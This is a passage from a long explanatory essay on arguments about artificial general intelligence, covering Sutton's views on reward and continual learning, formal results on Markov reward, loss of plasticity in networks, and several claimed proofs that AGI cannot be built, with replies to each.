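Patel offered the usual defence, that pretraining gives a model sensible habits which later learning from experience can build on. Sutton rejected this too, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something the system can check, and that a language model has nothing to check its guesses against. He also denied that such a model can predict what will happen in the world. He said it predicts what a person would say, and it is people who have a model of the world. When Patel pointed out that anyone can prompt a language model to predict a user's likely response, Sutton said that it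 would produce an answer but would not change if the answer turned out to be wrong.

One of Patel's two replies was that models do change course within a conversation. A model working on a mathematical problem may write that its approach is mistaken and try another. The ARC games have since provided better evidence. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while its weights stayed fixed, so it was learning during use. But it stored what it learned as text, and it did much worse when the software around it discarded its private reasoning. Sutton is right that the network itself had not changed, but he is wrong if he means that an unexpected event makes no difference to what a model does next.

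Patel also replied that developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step can be calculated, whereas a system has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world. But he accepted that such models "can have a goal to find the proof" and are in some way given that goal.

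That is a large concession, because it limits the complaint about goals to pretraining, and the language models people use in 2026 have all had further training. Coding is an exception as well as mathematics, since a coding agent gets a definite answer when it runs a program. Sutton's earlier account of goals also counts against him. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. By that standard, an agent that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass has the goal of passing them.

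Sutton's complaint still holds after training, when the reward normally stops. A model is then neither rewarded for repairing a user's program nor penalized for breaking it.

### Squirrels, infants and the bitter lesson

Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong foundation for a mind. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour. His former student Javed gave an illustration in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. If Javed moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound, because their bodies differ. A child can hear the word but has to discover the movements by trying.

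Patel objected that people learn a lot by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

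Language models prove theorems but lack most of what a squirrel can do, which makes it harder to believe that the abilities that distinguish people are just a thin layer on top of a squirrel's. Sutton has an answer in Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find advanced reasoning easy and ordinary movement and perception hard. The paradox explains why a machine might do mathematics before it can climb a tree, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn to climb before it can become generally intelligent.

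His other reason for distrusting imitation comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that make use of more computing power, such as search and learning, keep overtaking those systems. He directly opposes Marcus, who wants developers to add symbols and rules. Sutton told Patel that on this question learning and search have "just won the day".

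Many people cite the essay in support of scaling up language models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that these models are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing power, but they depend on human knowledge from the internet, which is finite. He called synthetic training data "a big mistake", because a program written by people can generate only a small and partly false world. Javed added that engineers still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

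The interviewer pointed out that self-driving cars learn largely in simulation, and Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. Javed's objection is weaker for mathematics and programming, where software can check any number of a model's attempts without an engineer reviewing each one.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Sutton's confidence in reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which he proposed in 2004. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If this is true and McCarthy's definition of intelligence is right, a complete solution to reinforcement learning would also be a complete solution to AI.

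The reward hypothesis is only that some reward can represent each goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and proposes that pursuing almost any one reward in a rich environment would produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, must recognise good nuts, control its paws, plan where to bury its food, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen would have to understand language to predict future mess, and would need social skills to persuade children to make less of it.

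The reward may come very late. Patel gave the example of someone who founds a company and earns nothing until they sell it ten years later. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The system learns a value function V, which estimates the total reward still to come from each situation. After each step, it calculates

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 before it captures a piece and 0.7 afterwards. If r is 0 and γ is 1, δ is 0.2. Because δ is positive, the program's tendency to make that capture is strengthened without waiting for the game to end. In the same way, a founder who wins an important customer can learn from the improved prospects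 before the company is sold.

The best evidence in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings and new ways of balancing attack and defence from a reward for winning. But all its abilities were for playing board games. Silver and colleagues expect a rich environment to produce the rest, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". This makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because if a system trained on reward fails to become intelligent, they can blame the environment or the algorithm. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward fails to explain knowledge, language, imitation and much else. Language models are also evidence against any claim that reward is necessary for such abilities, since they acquired most of their skill with language by predicting text. Sutton admitted to Patel that their success with language had surprised him.

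The reward hypothesis is precise enough to test mathematically. The standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the present situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no such reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

Their smallest example has only two situations. Suppose a robot always passes through a red room and then a blue one, and turns left or right in each. Its designer would accept left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. The designer has to choose four rewards, L₁ and R₁ for the turns in the red room and L₂ and R₂ for those in the blue room. The totals are:

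| Turns | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | L₁ + R₂ |
| Right, left | Yes | R₁ + L₂ |
| Left, left | No | L₁ + L₂ |
| Right, right | No | R₁ + R₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the designer can't pick numbers that give both acceptable routes higher totals than the unacceptable ones.

The designer could get acceptable behaviour by rewarding only left then right, but then the robot would lose its choice between two equally good routes. The designer could also let the robot remember its first turn and reward it for turning the other way. That solves the problem because the memory becomes part of the present situation, so the limit that Abel and colleagues found applies to rewards without memory. A language model always works from the text so far, so a reward for its answers can already depend on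 everything it has written.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, and among gambles that lead to different histories. A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
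|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A preference, or indifference, between any two options | Serving both justice and mercy, if one cannot compare them |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference | The fastest journey within a limit on average energy use |
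| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Saving time, but never at any risk of a crash |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can shrink a preference between two futures, but not create or reverse it | Turning the opposite way from last time |

The energy limit shows how a sensible goal can break a condition. Suppose a taxi must use at most 10 units of energy on average. Route A takes 30 minutes and 10 units, and route B takes 20 minutes and 12 units, so the taxi should prefer A. Now suppose that half of all journeys will use route C, which takes 25 minutes and 6 units. Combined with C, route A averages 8 units and route B averages 9. Both are within the limit, so the taxi should now prefer B, which is faster, although only the other journeys have changed.

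If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. Bowling and colleagues therefore show what Sutton's hypothesis assumes, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these assumptions exclude goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale.

The theorem also assumes that the preferences already exist. Deutsch's inquirer, who moves from steam to uranium, doesn't have them yet. Some reward might represent the inquirer's final preferences, but nobody could have written it down at the start.

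### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Sutton also argues that standard deep learning is bad at continual learning, and he has experimental evidence for this. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which Sutton co-authored, shows that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new. This problem is different from catastrophic forgetting, which researchers had long known about and in which training on new material destroys what a network learned before.

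They began with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They gave each network a long series of tasks in which it had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. On the early tasks, the networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. The same pattern appeared with many network designs and settings.

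In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to hurt, and by the end the old network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new one's.

The most dramatic failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-shaped robot received reward for moving forwards, and it learned with an algorithm that developers also use on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the units in its neural network had become inactive.

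Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy. Continual backpropagation trains the network as usual, but at each step it also resets a tiny proportion of the least useful units to random weights. This maintains a supply of fresh units, like those the network had at the beginning, and the network kept its ability to learn. On the ImageNet tasks, a standard technique that keeps weights small also worked, and the network was still improving after 5,000 tasks.

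The paper is therefore evidence against the ordinary way of training neural networks, but not against neural networks themselves. It also provides little direct evidence about large language models. Dohare and colleagues used older and smaller networks because a systematic study of large language models was far too expensive.

### Continual learning in 2026 and Oak Lab

The leading language models of 2026 still do most of their learning before release. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that claims of doctoral-level expertise make no sense for a system whose weights never change. Javed granted that there are exceptions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates the weights of its Tab and Composer models using data from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone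 else's data.

Javed says that updating a model after every example instead would destroy much of what it already knew. He also doesn't think notes and stored conversations can fully replace changing the weights. His example is people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years their brains replace something that had been true for decades, and they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

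Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls present deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. One of his ideas is to give each weight its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and have the system learn these step sizes as it runs. Most would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge. Another is to have the system keep generating new units at random and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does.

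Javed thinks the method could work for language models, but only if developers trained them with it from the beginning. The company's long-term target is a network with a trillion weights that learns continually on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. He admits that with present technology, just storing the weights would probably take more power than that.

These are the founders' hopes, and their published experiments cover much smaller systems. Developers can check a frozen model before release and know that it won't change, but a model that never stops learning can drift. The founders therefore also need another way to keep it stable. Sutton describes keeping such a mind coherent as his biggest ambition.

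Other companies want agents that learn on the job but don't reject language models. Creative Collaboration's *NeoCognition's $40M bet on self-learning AI agents* (2026) reports on NeoCognition, which raised its first funding in April and plans to give agents a way to build world models of the fields they work in. If this approach succeeded, Patel would be right that language models can be the starting point.

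### Too fixed a goal, or none

Sutton and Deutsch both deny that present systems are on the way to AGI, but their reasons conflict:

| Question | Deutsch | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with training on a fixed objective? | It gives the system a goal it can't revise | Predicting text gives the system no real goal |
| What does reward from outside do to a mind? | It ruins creative thought | It makes intelligence possible |
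| How do people differ from other animals? | Only people create explanations | Mostly in degree |
| What is imitation? | A creative act that requires understanding | A minor addition to trial and error |

The disagreement in the first row is partly about words. Deutsch treats the training objective as the system's goal, while Sutton counts only an outcome that the system acts to bring about. A language model that has only been pretrained therefore has a goal by Deutsch's definition but not by Sutton's. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for bringing about outcomes, which weakens Sutton's complaint considerably and strengthens Deutsch's somewhat. A critic can't consistently use both complaints against the same model at the same stage.

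Sutton and Deutsch disagree more deeply about reward. In his essay on reward and punishment, Deutsch calls a stream of external rewards poison to an AGI. Sutton told Patel that intelligence consists of changing one's actions to increase the rewards in the stream of experience. He also said that the choice of reward is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be nuts. Deutsch thinks a machine built to Sutton's design couldn't be general, and that it would be wrong to build one if it could.

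### Subgoals under one reward

Sutton's design for such a machine, OaK, might seem to offer a compromise, because the agent sets many of its own goals. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent that learns continually and keeps creating new abstractions. According to notes by galtay, the agent does the following in parallel:

1. It learns to maximise the main reward.
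2. It builds new features, meaning aspects of its situation that it can recognise, and ranks them.
3. It sets itself a subproblem for each highly ranked feature and learns to solve it.
4. It learns what its solutions lead to, and uses this knowledge to plan.
5. It keeps a record of how useful everything has been.

Suppose a kitchen robot notices that some jars have their lids off. Without being told to, it might set itself the subproblem of removing lids, practise until it succeeds, learn that this gives access to the contents, and use the skill in a plan. Much of this remains to be built. According to galtay, Sutton thinks that some steps depend on reliable continual learning, and that for at least one there are many ideas but no specific proposal.

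Deutsch could welcome subgoals that the agent invents, tests and drops, but the agent would judge them all by a reward it can't question. A chess player designed this way might make finding beautiful sacrifices a subgoal, and keep it because such sacrifices sometimes win. It would have no reason to lose a game for the sake of a beautiful sacrifice. Continual learning makes this worse from Deutsch's point of view. A language model stops being trained on reward at release, but Sutton's agent would receive reward for as long as it runs, so any drift away from pursuing that reward would tend to be corrected.

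Sutton suggests adding a reward for understanding the environment better. This would leave the agent free to investigate any subject, which comes closer to what Deutsch wants. But the developers would need a way to measure understanding. If they used accuracy of prediction, the agent would have a reason to become Deutsch's oracle, which predicts everything without explaining it.

Evolution separates the fixed criterion from the individual mind more clearly, since an animal never receives a signal of its reproductive success. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a terminal goal, which operates across generations, from the instrumental goals that serve it within a lifetime, such as a bacterium regulating its temperature.

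A hunger striker is a problem for this compromise. If reward means specific signals such as satiety and the absence of pain, the striker is acting against them for the sake of an idea, and an agent with the same freedom would need learned goals that could override its reward. If Sutton replies that the striker must find the protest more rewarding than food, then reward means whatever the person has come to value rather than a number fixed from outside. Deutsch would have little reason to object to reward in that sense, but it would give developers nothing definite to build.

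## Attempts to prove that AGI cannot be built

Sutton and Deutsch disagree about what an AGI would be like, but both think people could build one. Other critics claim to show that AGI cannot be built. Penrose based his argument on mathematical insight. More recent critics have argued from the physics of complex systems, the theory of computation, or biology.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

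Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They defend the claim against its critics in a new essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). The argument runs as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
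3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. A large computer program may be very complicated without being complex in this sense.

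The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that fails this test from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or shrink by a factor of 0.6. The two averages per round are:

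- Across many players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent.
- For one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

If everyone starts with £100, the expected sum after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. A low error on training examples guarantees a low error on later cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. They think people and their surroundings change too much for the distribution ever to stay the same.

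But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail. The gamble isn't ergodic either, yet two numbers describe it completely and a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model, and Landgrebe and Smith's equations don't identify it.

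### Must engineers model a human mind?

The obvious objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument comes from Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, which would include a brain. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that a simulation needs the right equations and the right starting state. For a brain, the starting state would be the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not forecast an open environment.

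The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but it also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's thesis. They say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. Deutsch could therefore still be right that a program for AGI exists, and the difficulty would be finding it. The remark about a single history is a weak argument, because a person's life is also a single history, and people can't forecast an open environment either.

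The larger gap is between the third step and the fourth. An intelligent machine doesn't have to be a model of a human. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and contains no model of how people play. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess is a closed game with explicit rules, but their own description of people raises the same problem. They write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If nobody can model such processes mathematically, the brain copes with them without an adequate mathematical model. A program might do so too, by acting, observing the result and adjusting. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no learning procedure can do what a brain does, but they mostly assert it.

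In support, they point out that drugs and psychiatric illness disturb thinking even when these affect only part of how the brain works, which suggests to them that intelligence needs the whole system. This is evidence that human brains depend on all their parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. In the second edition of their book, they also discuss practical intelligence, the know-how that people use without being conscious of it, and they think no training data for it could ever exist. However, developers can record a robot's movements and their results, and V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on such recordings.

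Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that relies on neural networks' ability to approximate functions. Like Chugg, they note that training may not find the right network, and they add that the approximation theorems assume a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. But a fixed function can include a way of adapting. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC games while its weights stayed the same.

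### Their case against benchmarks

The other objection is that rising benchmark scores show machines becoming more general. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many scores measure how well developers prepared for the test. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its auditors found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. The auditors also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems they examined.

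Memorised solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith also mention that leading models first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built to prevent memorisation, compared with over 70 per cent on the old one. They acknowledge that the newer test's tasks are longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

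They concede that a bad test can't show an ability is absent, and that the audits don't prove AGI impossible. But they predict that private, constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is false, because almost any paragraph a user types is a new sequence. If they mean new kinds of problem, the private games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to the test they ask for, and models improved on it rapidly in 2026. They could still object that those games have fixed rules. Their essay discusses neither the games nor the year's new mathematical proofs.

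### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thought is a computation, and therefore that a program for it exists. But it offers a proof that nobody can find that program in a realistic amount of time by learning from data.

The proof is about intractable problems. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n³, and intractable if no method does. If n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer can finish in a moment, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

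Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem is intractable, so they show instead that it is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. A fast method for solving all such problems would also break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

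Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any method of learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her data consists of pairs, each made up of a situation s and something that a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

P(A(s) is suitable) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those suitable in situation s, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is suitable. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Suppose there are 1,000 behaviours, of which ten suit each situation. Random choice is then right 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and ε is 1/n², Dr Ingenia needs a program that is right 1.01 per cent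 of the time. She doesn't have to find one at every attempt, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. It supplies samples of strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gives the right label every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. A fast method of solving Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve this one:

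1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the suitable behaviour.
2. Run the learning method several times to get several programs.
3. Test the programs on new samples and keep the best.
4. If it does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably find one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one. So if Dr Ingenia's problem were tractable, Perfect-vs-Chance would be too, which would contradict Hirahara's result.

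From this, van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which differs from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They draw the same conclusion about capacities such as language and reasoning. Dr Ingenia may use any method, so the theorem would also rule out Marcus's hybrids and LeCun's JEPA if they learned human behaviour from examples.

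### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses the wrong kind of data. Dr Ingenia's data is supposed to come from human behaviour, but the reduction gives her method any data that a fast program can generate. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns from every possible source of data, which computer scientists already knew in outline.

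He supports this with a reductio. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "AGI" throughout with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet". The proof would then show that no network could learn to do this, but networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that a program couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The theorem's low standard also shows the same problem. Suppose that staying silent is suitable in 20 per cent of the situations in the human data. A program that always stays silent is then right 20 per cent of the time, 20 times as often as random choice, so it meets Dr Ingenia's target. Nobody would call this program intelligent, but a learner could find it almost immediately. The hard cases in the proof lack even this much detectable regularity. Van Rooij and colleagues could demand a better score, but they would then need a new proof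 about human data.

Choosing guests for a large party shows how a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that occur. With 100 possible guests, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Suppose the host has three rules: Ann or Ben must come, Ben comes if Ann does, and Cat comes if Ben does. If the host leaves out Ben, the first rule requires Ann, and the second then requires Ben. So Ben must come, and by the third rule, so must Cat.

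When every rule involves at most two guests, a decision about one guest can force decisions about others. A program can try inviting one person and follow the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it leaves that person out; otherwise, it can keep the decision and never return to it. It needs at most 200 trials for 100 guests. But a rule such as "Ann, Ben or Cat must come" leaves two possibilities open when Ann stays away, and with many rules like this the possibilities can multiply. The general problem, which computer scientists call satisfiability, is NP-hard. Guerzhoy cites the two-part version, 2-SAT, as an example of how special structure can make it easy.

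The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about superintelligence and adds that someone may find a way to avoid a hard problem entirely. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains, for example, that finding proofs is provably hard if it means handling infinitely many possible statements. Mathematicians, and now language models, still prove some of the statements that interest people.

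Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. Some functions, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, are quick to calculate but apparently impossible to learn from examples. A defender of the theorem could argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be just as hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data includes the intermediate steps, and that it would very likely be tractable if the data included computer code for every algorithm people carry out. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that the hard-to-learn parts of human behaviour matter for intelligence.

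They would also have to consider the learner's inductive bias, which mattered in Marcus's copying problem too. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. The Poggio Lab at MIT argues that the world is learnable in principle because the functions worth learning are built from simple parts. The scrambling functions are also built from simple parts, so this can't be enough by itself, and the lab adds a condition on the geometry of the learning problem.

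Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. A workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

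Guerzhoy's appeal to evolution is weaker than his first argument. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, and it took billions of years. It also solved one problem of a fixed size, and by his own reasoning a result about all possible cases implies nothing about a single case. Children are a closer comparison because they learn human behaviour largely from other people, and they do it in years. But they start with evolved brains, so their example shows that a learner with the right inductive bias can succeed, not that developers know how to build one.

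The same paper finds that many sceptical arguments are claims about what a network can learn from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy includes LeCun's demand for world models among these, because a large enough network could represent such a model and the question is whether it can learn one from text. Deutsch's claim that training won't produce explanatory knowledge has a similar form. Experiments can provide evidence for or against such claims, but so far nobody has proved one.

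### Do goals require life?

The third argument that AGI cannot be built starts from biology. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that only living things have goals of their own. A cell builds the membrane and enzymes that keep it alive, and dies if it stops building them. Things such as sugar and poison are therefore good or bad for the cell itself. A computer program doesn't build or maintain the machine it runs on. On this view, nothing is good or bad for the program itself, and any goal it has comes from the people who wrote, trained or use it.

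Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman combine this with a claim about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that surroundings make possible for an organism. An engine block can hold a car's pistons, but can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can deduce all these uses from one another or write a complete list of them in advance. They conclude that an algorithm, which works within possibilities its programmers have defined, can't discover new uses the way organisms do.

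Jaeger developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He contrasts the small world of an algorithm, where every problem is well defined, with the large world of an organism, which has to work out what is relevant before it has a definite problem to solve. Jaeger thinks only a self-maintaining agent can do this, because relevance depends on what matters to that agent.

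The claim about affordances rests on a confusion between listing possibilities and finding them. People have no complete list of an engine block's uses either, but they think of one when they need it. A program can also generate answers that nobody stored in it, just as a few rules of grammar can generate an unlimited number of sentences. People describe inventions with a fixed alphabet, so it isn't enough for Jaeger to reply that the program's basic symbols are fixed. Experiments are needed to determine whether programs can find new uses for things as well as people do.

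The claim about goals is harder to test, because it concerns what makes a goal an agent's own. People who say goals can be programmed usually mean goals in Pinker's sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal. Jaeger can accept this and still deny that the thermostat cares about the temperature.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, think a goal is a state that guides attention, planning and action in the right way. On their view, a machine with such states has goals, whether evolution or an engineer put them there. People's first goals also came from a process they didn't choose. Jaeger's best answer is that a simulated organism need not have anything at stake, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the two sides disagree about whether a simulated goal is also a real goal.

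Even if Jaeger is right about goals, his conclusion about AGI doesn't yet follow. A bacterium maintains itself and so has goals of its own in his sense, but it isn't generally intelligent. He must also show that a system without such goals would fail at some intellectual work that people can do. The large-world argument is meant to show this, but a machine could learn what is relevant to its users, as a doctor learns what matters to patients with illnesses she has never had.

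Self-maintenance also explains some human goals better than others. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has a goal of his own, but it conflicts with keeping himself alive. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that only a living thing could have begun to care about anything. Deutsch, who wants an AGI to choose its goals for reasons, would not accept that those reasons must begin with survival. The argument also does not exclude a machine that repairs itself, finds its own energy and can fail at both. If such a machine could have goals of its own, the argument applies only to computers as engineers now build them and does not prove that AGI is impossible.
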